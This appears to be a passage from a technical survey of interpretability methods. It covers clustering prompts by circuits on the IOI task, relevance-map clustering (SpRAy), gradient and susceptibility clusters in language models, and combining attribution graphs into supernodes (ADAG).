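The IOI dataset has 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and the two name orders. The wordings vary the opening and the events, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden" and "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house". Franco and colleagues traced the prompts that each model completed correctly.

In GPT-2 small, the dendrogram split into one ABBA cluster and one BABA cluster, with no clear groups by wording within either. In Pythia-160M, the prompts formed many smaller clusters by wording, with little sign of a split by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, ABBA and BABA prompts tended to separate, but several clusters mixed name orders and wordings.

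The groups became easier to separate as the sets recorded more detail, from nodes to edges to pairs of an edge and a singular vector. The researchers judged this from the dendrograms and did not report a numerical measure of separation. Still, this trend would be expected if the model reuses components but sends different signals between them.

Franco and colleagues compared representative circuits for two wordings, "working at the" and "commuting to the", to see what separates Pythia's clusters. The circuits were very similar, and most of the matching signals went to the same heads. One difference was that head (4,5), which is head 5 in layer 4 counting both from 0, also acted on the second "to" in the "commuting to the" prompt. They suggest that the model may need this step to tell the two occurrences of "to" apart. That would be a small addition to a shared mechanism, so Pythia's clusters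 are weak evidence that the model processes these groups of prompts by different mechanisms.

### The signal that differs in GPT-2

Franco and colleagues added up all the signals entering each head in the two representative GPT-2 circuits and compared the totals. Many matched closely, and head (5,9), for example, received almost the same signals in both circuits. But the destination signals entering head (9,9), which copies the right name to the output, had a negative cosine similarity, so they pointed in partly opposite directions. The source signals entering that head had a similarity close to zero.

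The representative BABA prompt is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", and the answer is "Kelly". Four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that the researchers label "second item in a parallel pair". Head (8,6) writes a matching signal at the final "to". Because the two signals match, head (9,9) attends from the final "to" to "Kelly" and copies the name to the output.

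This route can't work in the ABBA representative, "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", because the answer, "Justin", is the first item. Head (9,9) instead relies on signals with vaguer labels, such as "structural or sequence-completing token", so it does the same job in both cases but receives different information. Both circuits also contain a signal from the same five MLP blocks that marks the answer as a proper noun.

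Franco and colleagues interpret this as two ways of finding the right name. But a single mechanism could also produce opposite signals, if one direction meant "attend to the first name" and its reverse meant "attend to the second". This would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that the repeated name's position has a greater effect than its identity. Opposite signals probably aren't the full explanation, because the two name orders still separate even though the sets used for clustering ignore each signal's sign. Copying the ABBA signal into a BABA prompt would help test whether the signal encodes position. If it does, head (9,9) should switch to attending to the first name.

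The labels are also uncertain. To label a signal automatically, one language model reads the 40 text snippets in which the signal is strongest and writes a short description. A second model then judges whether the description fits each of 20 of those snippets and 20 random ones. The descriptions fitted the strongest-signal snippets significantly better than the random ones for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The second model's median accuracy was 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 respectively, where guessing would give 0.50.

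Even these figures do not cover the label "second item in a parallel pair", because the researchers labelled the representative circuits with a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, and did not run the full evaluation. The snippets behind this label do seem to support it. They include code with variables named "ballX" and "ballY", and a passage about two proteins called IRS-1 and IRS-2. Wrong labels would undermine the account of what the signals mean, but not the evidence that GPT-2's circuits differ by name order.

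### The same comparison with edge attributions

Rai and colleagues also ran their transfer and clustering tests on ABBA and BABA prompts. GPT-2 small is the only model that both groups of researchers studied. These are the faithfulness scores:

| Model and scoring method | ABBA circuit on ABBA | ABBA circuit on BABA | BABA circuit on BABA | BABA circuit on ABBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, EAP-IG | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
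| GPT-2 small, exact patching | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Qwen, EAP-IG | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Llama, EAP-IG | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

In GPT-2 small, transfer fails only from ABBA to BABA prompts. With EAP-IG, the ABBA circuit falls 0.33 short of the BABA circuit on BABA prompts, while the BABA circuit falls only 0.04 short of the ABBA circuit on ABBA prompts. The asymmetry is clearer with exact patching, where the BABA circuit does better on ABBA prompts than the ABBA circuit itself.

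This fits the ACC++ traces fairly well. If only BABA prompts need the "second item" route, a circuit found on ABBA prompts could lack some of the route's edges. A BABA circuit could still work on ABBA prompts, since keeping an edge keeps every signal that travels along it. But, as with other one-way transfers, the scores alone would also fit a single mechanism that needs more edges on BABA prompts.

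The clustering results agree more directly. In GPT-2, k-means mostly separated ABBA from BABA prompts, while passive prompts from the same mixture (such as "John was given a drink by") fell into all three clusters. EAP-IG uses counterfactual prompts to measure effects on the answer, while ACC++ measures effects on attention without such prompts. Agreement between such different methods makes it less likely that the split in GPT-2 is an artefact of either one.

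In both Qwen and Llama, k-means put ABBA and BABA prompts in the same cluster. The transfer scores also suggest little difference between the name orders. Qwen's shortfalls are at most 0.04, about the size of the noise. Llama's ABBA circuit falls 0.14 short on BABA prompts, which is above the noise floor, but it is the weaker circuit on both name orders. It scores 0.85 on each, while the BABA circuit scores about 1 on each.

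GPT-2 small may therefore be an unusual model to generalise from, even though much research on IOI relies on it. Its small size cannot fully explain why its circuits split by name order, since Pythia-160M is about as small and its circuits do not.

Rai and colleagues' results also show that a GPT-2 circuit found on a mixture of ABBA and BABA prompts is about a third less faithful on ABBA prompts than a circuit found on ABBA alone. With EAP-IG, the mixed circuit scored 0.40 on ABBA, compared with 0.59 for the ABBA circuit. With exact patching, the scores were 0.57 and 0.87. The mixed circuit did better on BABA prompts, scoring 0.76 with EAP-IG and 0.95 with exact patching. Miller and colleagues had also found higher faithfulness on BABA than on ABBA when they retested the original IOI circuit.

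### IOI in four languages

Franco and colleagues next translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese. Their multilingual dataset has 800 prompts, spread over the four languages, four wordings and two name orders, and uses names natural in each language. They traced the prompts in mGPT, a model trained on many languages, and in Gemma-2 2B.

Mostly the same heads and MLP blocks were active in all four languages, but the signals differed more. In mGPT, the circuits grouped first by name order, so an English ABBA prompt was closer to a French ABBA prompt than to an English BABA prompt. Within each name order, they grouped by language, although Spanish and Portuguese prompts partly mixed. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits grouped by language but not by name order.

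The researchers also tested whether more closely related languages have more similar circuits. For each pair of languages, they matched prompts with the same wording and name order and averaged the Jaccard distances between their circuits. They then compared these averages with distances from URIEL+, a database of linguistic features. In mGPT, the correlation was 0.83 with syntactic distance and 0.88 with genetic distance, which measures how distantly two languages are related by descent. In Gemma-2 2B, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84, but four other kinds of linguistic distance, including phonological and geographic distance, showed no significant correlation.

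These correlations rest on only six pairs of languages, and the researchers call them suggestive. The pairs are not independent, because each language appears in three of them. Three pairs consist of English and a Romance language, and the other three consist of two Romance languages. A gap between English and the Romance languages could produce a high correlation, even if the circuits did not reflect any finer differences in how the languages are related.

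The language clusters could also reflect differences in vocabulary, even if the model follows the same steps to find the right name in each language. Spanish and Portuguese prompts contain many similar words, such as "Cuando" and "Quando", and the model may send similar signals because the tokens are similar. Vocabulary doesn't explain the grouping by name order as easily, because an ABBA prompt and a BABA prompt in the same language can contain exactly the same words.

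## Clustering examples from natural data by relevance maps and gradients

DCD-Cluster needs a known answer and a counterfactual prompt for every example, and the IOI traces started from sentences written to a template. Natural data lacks this structure, but researchers have grouped natural examples since 2019 using signals that don't require finding a circuit: which parts of an input affected the output, how the loss depends on the model's weights, or when during training the model learned to make a prediction. Because these signals don't identify a circuit, the clusters may reflect similar inputs and outputs instead of a shared mechanism.

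### Relevance maps and the eigengap

The earliest of these methods was built for image classifiers. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, wanted to find classifiers that give the right answer for a bad reason. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), has four steps:

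1. Compute a relevance map for each image. The method starts with the classifier's score for a class and passes it back through the layers, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. The pixels' shares add up to the score.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20.
3. Group the maps by spectral clustering.
4. Use the eigengap to find well-separated clusters, and inspect those by eye.

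Spectral clustering turns the maps into a graph by connecting each one to its nearest neighbours. Let W be a matrix with a 1 for every connected pair and 0 elsewhere, and let D be a diagonal matrix with each map's number of connections. The graph Laplacian is

L = D − W

The number of eigenvalues of L that equal zero is the number of separate pieces in the graph. Real data seldom splits cleanly, so researchers look for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump, which is the eigengap. Here are the eigenvalues for three invented graphs of six images:

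| Connections | Eigenvalues of L | Clusters suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of three, fully connected within each group | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2 |
| The same groups, plus one connection between them | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 | 2 |
| Every image connected to every other | 0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 1 |

The eigenvectors show which image belongs where. In the second graph, the eigenvector for 0.44 has the values 1, 1 and 0.56 on one group and −1, −1 and −0.56 on the other, so k-means can easily separate them. The eigengap can also suggest a single cluster, which DCD-Cluster never returns. (The same algorithm can group a model's features instead of its examples.)

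### The tag in the horse photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of the image. They recognised horses almost equally well, with average precisions of 82% and 80%, so comparing their scores would not have revealed that they worked differently.

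For the Fisher vector classifier, the eigenvalues from clustering the relevance maps suggested four clusters of horse photographs. The relevant pixels showed a horse and rider in one cluster, and hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the other two clusters, they showed a copyright tag; one cluster contained portrait photographs and the other landscape photographs. About a fifth of the benchmark's horse photographs had such a tag, which had gone unnoticed for years.

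The researchers then edited the photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a photograph of a car, it classified the car as a horse. The same edits hardly changed the neural network's output. But SpRAy found a different problem in the neural network, which partly recognised aeroplanes by the plain blue padding that the researchers had added to make the images square. Changing the padding strongly affected its output.

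These edits are good evidence that the classifiers used different parts of the image in different clusters, but weaker evidence about the number of mechanisms. The two tag clusters may differ only in where the tag lands after a portrait or landscape map is resized to a square. Conversely, a relevance map shows which pixels mattered but not which components processed them, so two mechanisms that use the same pixels could produce the same map.

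Lapuschkin and colleagues also clustered the photographs themselves, which is like clustering prompts by a text embedding (a list of numbers that represents what a text is about). The horse photographs formed one connected cluster, arranged by colour and scene layout. The neural network's relevance maps also formed a single cluster. All three analyses used the same photographs, so the Fisher vector classifier's four clusters can't come from the photographs alone. Clustering the inputs themselves is a useful control for any method meant to group examples by mechanism.

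### How reliably SpRAy finds known groups

Anders and colleagues extended SpRAy from finding artefacts to removing them. Delzer and Bender (2026) describe the method in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. It uses SpRAy's clusters to label which images contain the artefact, and uses those labels to find a direction in one layer's activations that marks the artefact. It then adds a step to the model that gives every image the same value along that direction. SpRAy can also use relevance scores from deeper layers, which helps with features that overlap in the image, such as texture and colour.

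Delzer and Bender also tested how well SpRAy recovers groups that are known in advance. They trained classifiers on datasets in which a misleading feature usually went with the right answer. For example, smiling faces usually had a more opaque watermark than other faces. Most of the datasets had 1,000 images, and the smallest groups had only 10. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Misleading feature | Classifier's accuracy on its worst group | SpRAy's label accuracy in its worst group |
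|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, both classes skewed | background brightness | 1.8% | 81.8% |
| Squares, one class skewed | background brightness | 12.0% | 98.4% |
| Smiling, both classes skewed | watermark opacity | 7.3% | 20.0% |
| Smiling, one class skewed | watermark opacity | 1.0% | no usable labels |
| Blond hair, both classes skewed | gender | 38.2% | no usable labels |
| Ovarian follicles | follicle size | 48.1% | 63.4% |

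Delzer and Bender obtained usable labels for five of the nine dataset versions. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they had to draw the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the misleading feature could have done the same.

The failure on blond hair is hard to interpret because the classifier depended less on gender than other classifiers did on brightness or watermarks, so there may have been less to find. On Smiling with one class skewed, the classifier was right on only 1.0% of its worst group, which means it relied heavily on the watermark, yet SpRAy still didn't give usable groups. A failure to find clusters with SpRAy is therefore weak evidence that a model handles all its inputs in the same way.

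Some clusters followed features the researchers hadn't planned. In one dataset of tissue images, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that covered part of the picture, and in the blond-hair data it grouped them by background colour. The classifiers may have used these features, but there were no labels to check this against.

### Why gradients might identify a mechanism

For language models, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replaced relevance maps with gradients. They hypothesised that a model's abilities consist of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they called quanta, and they tried to list these by clustering the tokens that the model predicts. Their method is called quanta discovery from gradients (QDG):

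1. For each token yᵢ and the text xᵢ before it, compute gᵢ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, which has one entry per weight.
2. Scale every gradient to length 1, giving ĝᵢ. The product ĝᵢ · ĝⱼ is then the cosine similarity of two gradients.
3. Convert each cosine into a similarity between 0 and 1:

   Sᵢⱼ = 1 − arccos(ĝᵢ · ĝⱼ) / π

4. Apply spectral clustering, with S in place of the matrix of connections W.

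Gradients that point the same way have a similarity of 1, perpendicular ones 0.5, and opposite ones 0.

Weights the model doesn't need for a prediction should have gradients close to zero. If the model uses the same module for two predictions, both gradients should be large in that module and may point in similar directions. If it uses different modules, the gradients should hardly overlap.

A single weight matrix shows when this works. Suppose the matrix receives the input h at one token position, and let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. The gradient with respect to its weights is then δhᵀ, and for two predictions the product of the gradients is

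g₁ · g₂ = (δ₁ · δ₂)(h₁ · h₂)

The product is large and positive if the matrix received similar inputs both times and changing its output would have similar effects on both losses. Two predictions that share a mechanism can meet both conditions, but so can two predictions whose prompts have similar wording and the same answer. An equally serious problem is that a mechanism that can copy any word may have very different h and δ for different words, so its gradients may not be similar at all.

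Michaud and colleagues tried to limit this problem by leaving out the gradients for the weights that convert tokens into the residual stream and the residual stream into logits, since these may reflect the input and output more than the computation. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because similar words also produce similar inputs to the layers in between.

### What the gradient clusters contain

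Comparing every pair of gradients takes a lot of computation, so Michaud and colleagues used the smallest model in the Pythia family, with 19 million weights outside the embeddings. They chose 10,000 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, and kept only tokens to which the model gave a probability above about 90%. If the model can't predict a token, it may have no mechanism for predicting it.

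With the number of clusters set to 400, many but not all of them made sense. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually for a consistent reason. Some were more abstract, such as one where the model continued a numbered sequence, so the right answers were different numbers. The researchers also applied QDG to a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. One cluster contained predictions of "time" after "Once upon a", and another seemed to involve repeating the right noun from earlier in the story.

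Before clustering, Michaud and colleagues removed tokens that the model could predict by copying from an earlier repetition of the same three-token sequence, partly because such tokens are very common and partly because QDG did not cluster them together well in early experiments. This copying, known as induction, is one of the best-understood mechanisms in language models, and it works for almost any token. A method that grouped predictions by mechanism should therefore put many of these tokens together. QDG's poor results on them suggest that its clusters depend heavily on the particular words involved.

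The researchers ran one test with known groups. They trained a small network on 500 subtasks, each of which is to determine whether the number of 1s among three particular bits is odd or even. Each subtask also has its own input bit, which indicates that the network should do that subtask. Gradients from the same subtask were more similar on average than gradients from different subtasks, but the cluster sizes didn't match the known subtask sizes. They fell off with a slope of about −1.1 instead of −1.4. The test also doesn't show that gradients can separate mechanisms when the inputs look alike, because the extra input bits alone are enough to separate these subtasks perfectly.

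Michaud and colleagues call gradient similarity a crude proxy for mechanism and describe the clusters as examples for others to study. They also note that assigning each token to one cluster assumes that predicting it involves only one skill, which is probably unrealistic. For most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes, as it would if several skills contributed.

### A circuit for each cluster

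A cluster of natural examples can replace a hand-written task, as in Marks and colleagues' (2025) work on sparse feature circuits. According to *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026), Marks and colleagues formed the clusters with Michaud and colleagues' technique, then used features to find circuits for them. The features came from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce a model's activations with only a few units active at a time.

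Because the clusters come from natural data, nobody has to decide in advance which behaviours to study. But a cluster's circuit is still an average over many examples, so it can mix mechanisms just as a task circuit can.

Two clusters with different circuits could also be an example of the phantom specialization that Bayat Makou and colleagues found. But finding a circuit for each cluster at least makes a transfer test possible. For natural text, that test needs a different way of switching components off, because a sentence from a web page has no matched counterfactual prompt.

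### Loss curves split by direction

More recent work looks at when a model learns to make each prediction. If the loss on two tokens drops at the same point in training, the model may have learned a skill that both of them need. But the loss on one token can depend on several skills, and their separate drops can add up to a smooth curve that hides them all.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore split each token's loss curve into parts. Training moves the weights through a space with one dimension per weight, and their method, POLCA, estimates how much of the change in loss came from movement along a chosen direction b. Between checkpoints t and t + 1, this is approximately

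(b · ∇L(x; θₜ)) × (b · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ))

Here θₜ is the list of weights at checkpoint t. The first factor measures how strongly the loss on example x depends on movement along b, and the second measures how far training moved the weights in that direction. The full method adds a correction for curvature. The researchers used the directions in which the loss curved most sharply at successive checkpoints, and dropped those that didn't reduce the loss overall. They clustered the curves for each direction separately, so a token could belong to several clusters. Allowing several clusters per token suits a model that runs several mechanisms at once better than giving each token a single label does.

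Their main test used a small transformer that adds three-digit numbers. To get some digits right, the model has to carry a 1 from the column to the right. The researchers checked whether any cluster consisted mostly of digits that need a carry:

| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in any cluster |
|---|---|
| Loss on each token | 0.514 |
| Change in loss on each token | 0.524 |
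| Loss split by individual weight | 0.792 |
| Loss split by direction (POLCA) | 0.973 |

Two random digits add up to 10 or more 45% of the time, so 0.514 is close to chance. Taking the highest value favours methods that produce many clusters, as POLCA does by clustering every direction separately. But this probably doesn't explain all of POLCA's advantage, because a cluster from the second direction alone was 90% carries.

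This is better evidence than a cluster of identical tokens, because you can't tell from the answer digit whether there was a carry. A 7 could come from 3 + 4, or 3 + 3 and a carried 1. Still, the carry labels come from the sums, not the model's internals. They show that the model learned the carry cases along a shared direction, but not that it uses separate components for them.

The evidence from English text is weaker. Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model on Wikipedia and found that 22 of the 26 directions they kept had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical label. For example, one cluster contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The automatic labels were based only on the predicted token and the three tokens before it, so they can show that the examples in a cluster look alike, but not that the model processes them the same way.

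POLCA also needs many saved checkpoints, so it can't be applied to a model if only the final weights are available. Its curvature calculations take a lot of compute, and the researchers used it only on small models.

### Susceptibility clusters

Gordon and colleagues use a signal that needs only the trained model. They let the weights vary randomly around their trained values, making changes less likely the more they raise the overall loss. They then measure how variation in each component goes together with variation in the loss on each token. For a component C and a token y after the text x, the susceptibility is

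χ = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ(w) − L(w)]

In the formula, w is the set of weights being varied, ℓ is the loss on this token, L is the average loss over all text, and φ_C tracks the effect of changes in C. According to *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), a negative susceptibility means that the changes in C that lower the overall loss tend to make this token more likely, and a positive one means that they tend to make it less likely. Susceptibility also describes, up to a constant factor, how C would respond if the token had slightly more weight in the training data.

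Each token then has a list of susceptibilities, one per attention head. Gordon and colleagues computed these lists for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M and connected each token to those with similar lists. They looked for sets of tokens with low conductance, which is roughly the number of connections that leave a set divided by the total number of connections its members have. In the earlier graph of two groups joined by one connection, each group has a conductance of 1/7, while a random set in a large graph has a conductance close to 1. The search looks for one set at a time, so it can leave tokens out, whereas k-means assigns every token to a cluster.

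The search found 510 clusters, and Gordon and colleagues tested whether the clusters depend on more than which token is predicted. Asterisks used for multiplication fell into different clusters from asterisks used for formatting, and opening quotation marks were separate from closing ones. Different tokens with the same role also appeared together, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. The researchers suggest that the separate clusters for one token involve distinct computational mechanisms.

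The test rules out clusters based only on the output token, but not clusters based on similar contexts, since a multiplication sign usually appears among numbers and variables and a formatting asterisk among ordinary words. Clusters of plain embeddings might well make the same distinctions. Gordon and colleagues cite Dalvi and colleagues (2022), who found 1,000 clusters in the activations of the language model BERT. A more demanding test would be to find tokens that an embedding groups together but susceptibilities separate, and then check whether the model needs different components for them.

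Two further checks have similar limits. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a sparse autoencoder feature, but the features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M. The clusters also remained coherent when the researchers recomputed the susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Both results suggest the clusters follow real patterns in text that several models have learned. They are weaker evidence of how any one model processes those patterns, because different models could learn the same pattern in different ways.

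Gordon and colleagues' own theory points in the same direction. They write each token's susceptibility as a sum over statistical patterns in the data:

χ(xy) = Σ s_αβ(xy) χ_αβ − χ̄

The weight s_αβ(xy) depends only on the data and measures how much a pair of patterns, α and β, accounts for y following x. The response χ_αβ depends on the model, and χ̄ is a constant that makes the average zero. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar statistical reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities in any model. The model determines which differences between tokens show up, since a pattern it hasn't learned produces little response.

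The best evidence that susceptibilities reflect mechanism comes from induction, the kind of copying that QDG had trouble clustering. *Structural Inference* (2025), which introduced susceptibilities, linked induction patterns in the data to the attention heads that carry out induction in a model with 3 million parameters. *Patterning* (2026) then made the induction circuit in a small language model form earlier or later by reweighting training examples according to the second principal component of their susceptibilities. This is a causal test of only one direction in the susceptibility data, in a model trained for the purpose. Comparable tests of the 510 clusters would have to show that the model relies on different components for different clusters.

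## Combining attribution graphs from many prompts

Each attribution graph covers only one prompt, so researchers have to compare many graphs to find groups of prompts. Graphs for different prompts often share few nodes. Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas and another asks the same about Oakland. The first graph may contain features for Texas where the second has features for California. Comparing the two lists of nodes would make the prompts look different even if the model took the same steps on both.

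In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) traced small models' responses to disclosures of suicidal thoughts and counted how often exactly the same features recurred. They took the 100 most influential features from each response and merged repeats at different token positions. This left 640 entries for seven Llama-3.2-1B responses, but only 91 features appeared in more than one response. A consensus circuit, which keeps only the nodes that most graphs share, would leave out whatever distinguishes one group of prompts from another. A fuller comparison needs units that can be matched across graphs, such as supernodes that mean the same thing on every prompt.

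### How ADAG groups neurons

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds this vocabulary automatically. Its nodes are the model's MLP neurons instead of learned features. To score a neuron on a prompt, it multiplies the neuron's activity by the gradient of the summed logits of the five most likely next tokens. It keeps the neuron in that prompt's graph if the score exceeds 0.5% of that sum.

People who form supernodes by hand usually look at the text on which a feature is most active and the output tokens it directly promotes. This evidence can miss the influence of distant text. Arora and colleagues sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers.

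ADAG therefore gives each neuron an attribution profile on each prompt, made up of two lists:

- Input attribution: xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ for each input token i, which estimates how much of the neuron's activity comes from that token.
- Output contribution: f · ∂ℓⱼ/∂f for each candidate output j, which estimates how much the neuron adds to that output's logit.

Here xᵢ is the token's embedding, f is the neuron's activity and ℓⱼ is the logit. Two neurons can have matching input lists but opposite output lists, for example if both respond to "Dallas" but one raises the logit of "Austin" and the other lowers it.

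The neurons are then grouped in four steps:

1. For each prompt whose graph contains both neurons of a pair, compute the cosine similarity of their input lists, a, and of their output lists, b.
2. Replace negative values with zero and take the harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b).
3. Average the result over those prompts. If no graph contains both neurons, set their similarity to 0.
4. Apply spectral clustering to the similarities, with the number of clusters chosen by hand. Each cluster is a supernode.

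The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. Here are invented values for one pair of neurons:

| Prompt | Input similarity | Output similarity | Harmonic mean | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 (one neuron absent) | – | – | left out | left out |
| Average | | | 0.42 | 0.53 |

Arora and colleagues compared this procedure with k-means on the joined profiles, using a set of questions about state capitals and 64 clusters for each method. With k-means, 10.3% of pairs of neurons in the same cluster had opposite effects on every output, compared with 0.0% for ADAG. ADAG's clusters were also much more even in size, but its silhouette score was only 0.19, which means that many neurons lie almost as close to another supernode as to their own.

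Step 3 is a weakness if the aim is to find mechanistic subpopulations. The neurons in the example work together on prompt 1 and against each other on prompt 2, but a pair that is moderately similar on both prompts could have the same average of 0.42. ADAG also assigns each neuron to the same supernode on every prompt, so it can't represent a neuron whose role changes from one group of prompts to another.

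### Automatic descriptions

ADAG next describes each supernode in words. One language model generates candidate descriptions from the supernode's average profile. A second model predicts the profile from only a description and the prompts. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

Arora and colleagues tested this on eight supernodes built by hand. For input attributions, the automatic descriptions had a mean score of 0.774, compared with 0.779 for an expert's. For output contributions, they scored 0.812, compared with the expert's 0.648. The comparison favours the automatic method because the researchers used the same score to pick the best of 20 automatic descriptions.

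Some descriptions are still poor. One supernode for Texas responds to "Dallas", but its description also lists "hard drinks" as an example of a location.

### The state-capitals test

Earlier work had found that models answer the Dallas question in two steps, first recalling the state and then its capital. Arora and colleagues ran ADAG on the whole set of capitals questions and tested the supernodes by setting their neurons to zero. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas prompt, and most supernodes made little difference when removed.

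The results for three prompts show which supernodes the prompts share. In this table, the unrelated supernode is one whose label concerns Warwick, a city in Rhode Island:

| Right answer | Its probability without an unrelated supernode | Its probability without the state's own supernode | Top output without the "capital" supernode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 96.9% | 52.7% | Texas (93.4%) |
| Sacramento | 94.5% | 89.1% | California (87.1%) |
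| Atlanta | 33.6% | 5.5% | Georgia (96.5%) |

Without the "capital" supernode, the model names the state on all three prompts, which is good evidence that they share the second step. The evidence for the first step is mixed. Removing the Texas and Georgia supernodes greatly impairs the model's answers, but removing the California one has little effect. Other neurons may carry the same information, or the clustering may have put some of the relevant neurons elsewhere.

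Labels can also mislead on individual prompts. Removing a supernode labelled as suppressing southern capitals raised the probability of "Austin" to 98.4%, as expected. But on the Georgia prompt, removing it lowered the probability of "Atlanta" to 26.6% and made "Georgia" more likely. According to its longer description, the supernode also suppresses state names, which the short label omits.

### From groups of neurons to profiles of prompts

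ADAG groups neurons, and it doesn't assign prompts to groups. But its supernodes make it possible to summarise each prompt in a short list. For supernode k and prompt x, add up the attribution scores of the supernode's neurons:

p_k(x) = Σ α(f, x), summed over the neurons f in supernode k

With 64 supernodes, every prompt has a profile of 64 numbers in the same order, however many neurons its graph contains. Researchers could compare these profiles by cosine similarity or cluster them as they cluster edge attributions. Arora and colleagues plot single entries of the profile across prompts but don't compare or cluster whole profiles in these ways.

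Their plots for addition show examples of such groups. They traced 10,000 sums and formed 256 supernodes. One supernode tends to be active only when the total is close to 40 or 140, and another when the total is even. The sum 18 + 24 activates both, so the groups of prompts overlap, and the profile records that this prompt belongs to both.

For state capitals, the profiles would probably exaggerate the differences between prompts. ADAG puts the Texas and California neurons in separate supernodes because they respond to different tokens and promote different answers. A Texas prompt and a California prompt would then share the entry for "capital" but differ in the entries for the states, even though the model takes the same two steps for both. Clustering the profiles could produce one group per state, much as clustering edge attributions can separate prompts whose circuits are interchangeable.

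### Wordings of a medical request

Arora and colleagues also used supernodes to study why a model's behaviour changes with wording. Earlier researchers had measured how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful advice for each of 150 wordings of one medical request, and the rate ranged from 0% to 88.5%. Arora and colleagues traced a graph for each wording and grouped the neurons into 20 supernodes.

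Attribution to one supernode correlated at −0.70 with the rate of harmful answers, and attribution to another correlated at +0.71, so each on its own accounts for about half of the variation in the rate. Picking the strongest of 20 correlations inflates these values a little, but chance alone would almost never produce values this large with 150 wordings.

A gradual shift from one supernode to the other would produce the same correlations, so they don't show that the wordings fall into two groups. The correlations may also partly reflect vocabulary, because a supernode that responds mainly to one word will have high attribution only for wordings that contain that word.

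Changing the activity of these two supernodes moved the rate of harmful answers in the direction their correlations predicted. Changing two others, with correlations of −0.57 and −0.41, moved the rate in the opposite direction from what their correlations predicted. A supernode's correlation with a behaviour across prompts therefore does not reliably predict its causal effect.

### Supernodes from a language model

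A simpler way to form supernodes is to have a language model read descriptions of the features and sort them. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) does this for Gemma-2-2B. The annotating model first groups the 50 most influential features, then assigns the rest in batches, then merges or drops groups. Annotating a graph of 40 to 80 features this way costs about five cents, while a person can need one to two hours to do it by hand.

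The method was tested on 100 two-step questions about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. It found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of the 100 graphs. In two of the other three, the annotating model missed the relevant features, and the third had none. The annotating model is also given the prompt, so it could guess a label such as "Texas" without relying on the features. But suppressing the supernodes made the right answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely, which suggests that they are more than guesses.

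The method ignores each feature's layer and position, and how features influence each other. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the structure other researchers had found. It also names the supernodes separately for each graph, so it is unclear whether "Texas" in one graph and "southern state" in another mean the same thing.

Goel and colleagues adapted the method to compare graphs. They pooled the most influential features from all of a model's responses, then had a language model propose a fixed list of 12 to 30 concepts and assign every feature to a concept or to "other". For Llama, 240 of the 640 entries fitted no concept. Of the 21 concepts, 19 appeared in at least two responses, but none in all seven.

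They then summed the edges between each pair of concepts over the responses. The sum keeps the signs, so a connection that is positive in one group of responses and negative in another can cancel out, as edge P did in the earlier example. The researchers also recorded which responses contain each edge. This helps show where a connection is missing, but not where its sign changes. They presented the graphs as descriptions of recurring concepts and did not test whether the concepts cause the responses.

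### Probe prompts

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) uses fixed rules to give supernodes comparable roles. For each prompt, a language model writes four or five related prompts, and the researchers record where each feature is active on them. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" is put in a supernode called "Texas". One that peaks just before "Austin", on words such as "is", is put in "Say (Austin)". For the Dallas prompt, the rules placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight supernodes.

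Each supernode about a city, state or capital also belongs to a field for the input, the intermediate step or the answer. This solves the problem with the Texas and California neurons, because their supernodes have different names but belong to the same field. Birardi and Paulo tested whether the fields correspond by suppressing one state's supernodes and amplifying another's. If they do, the model should name the second state's capital.

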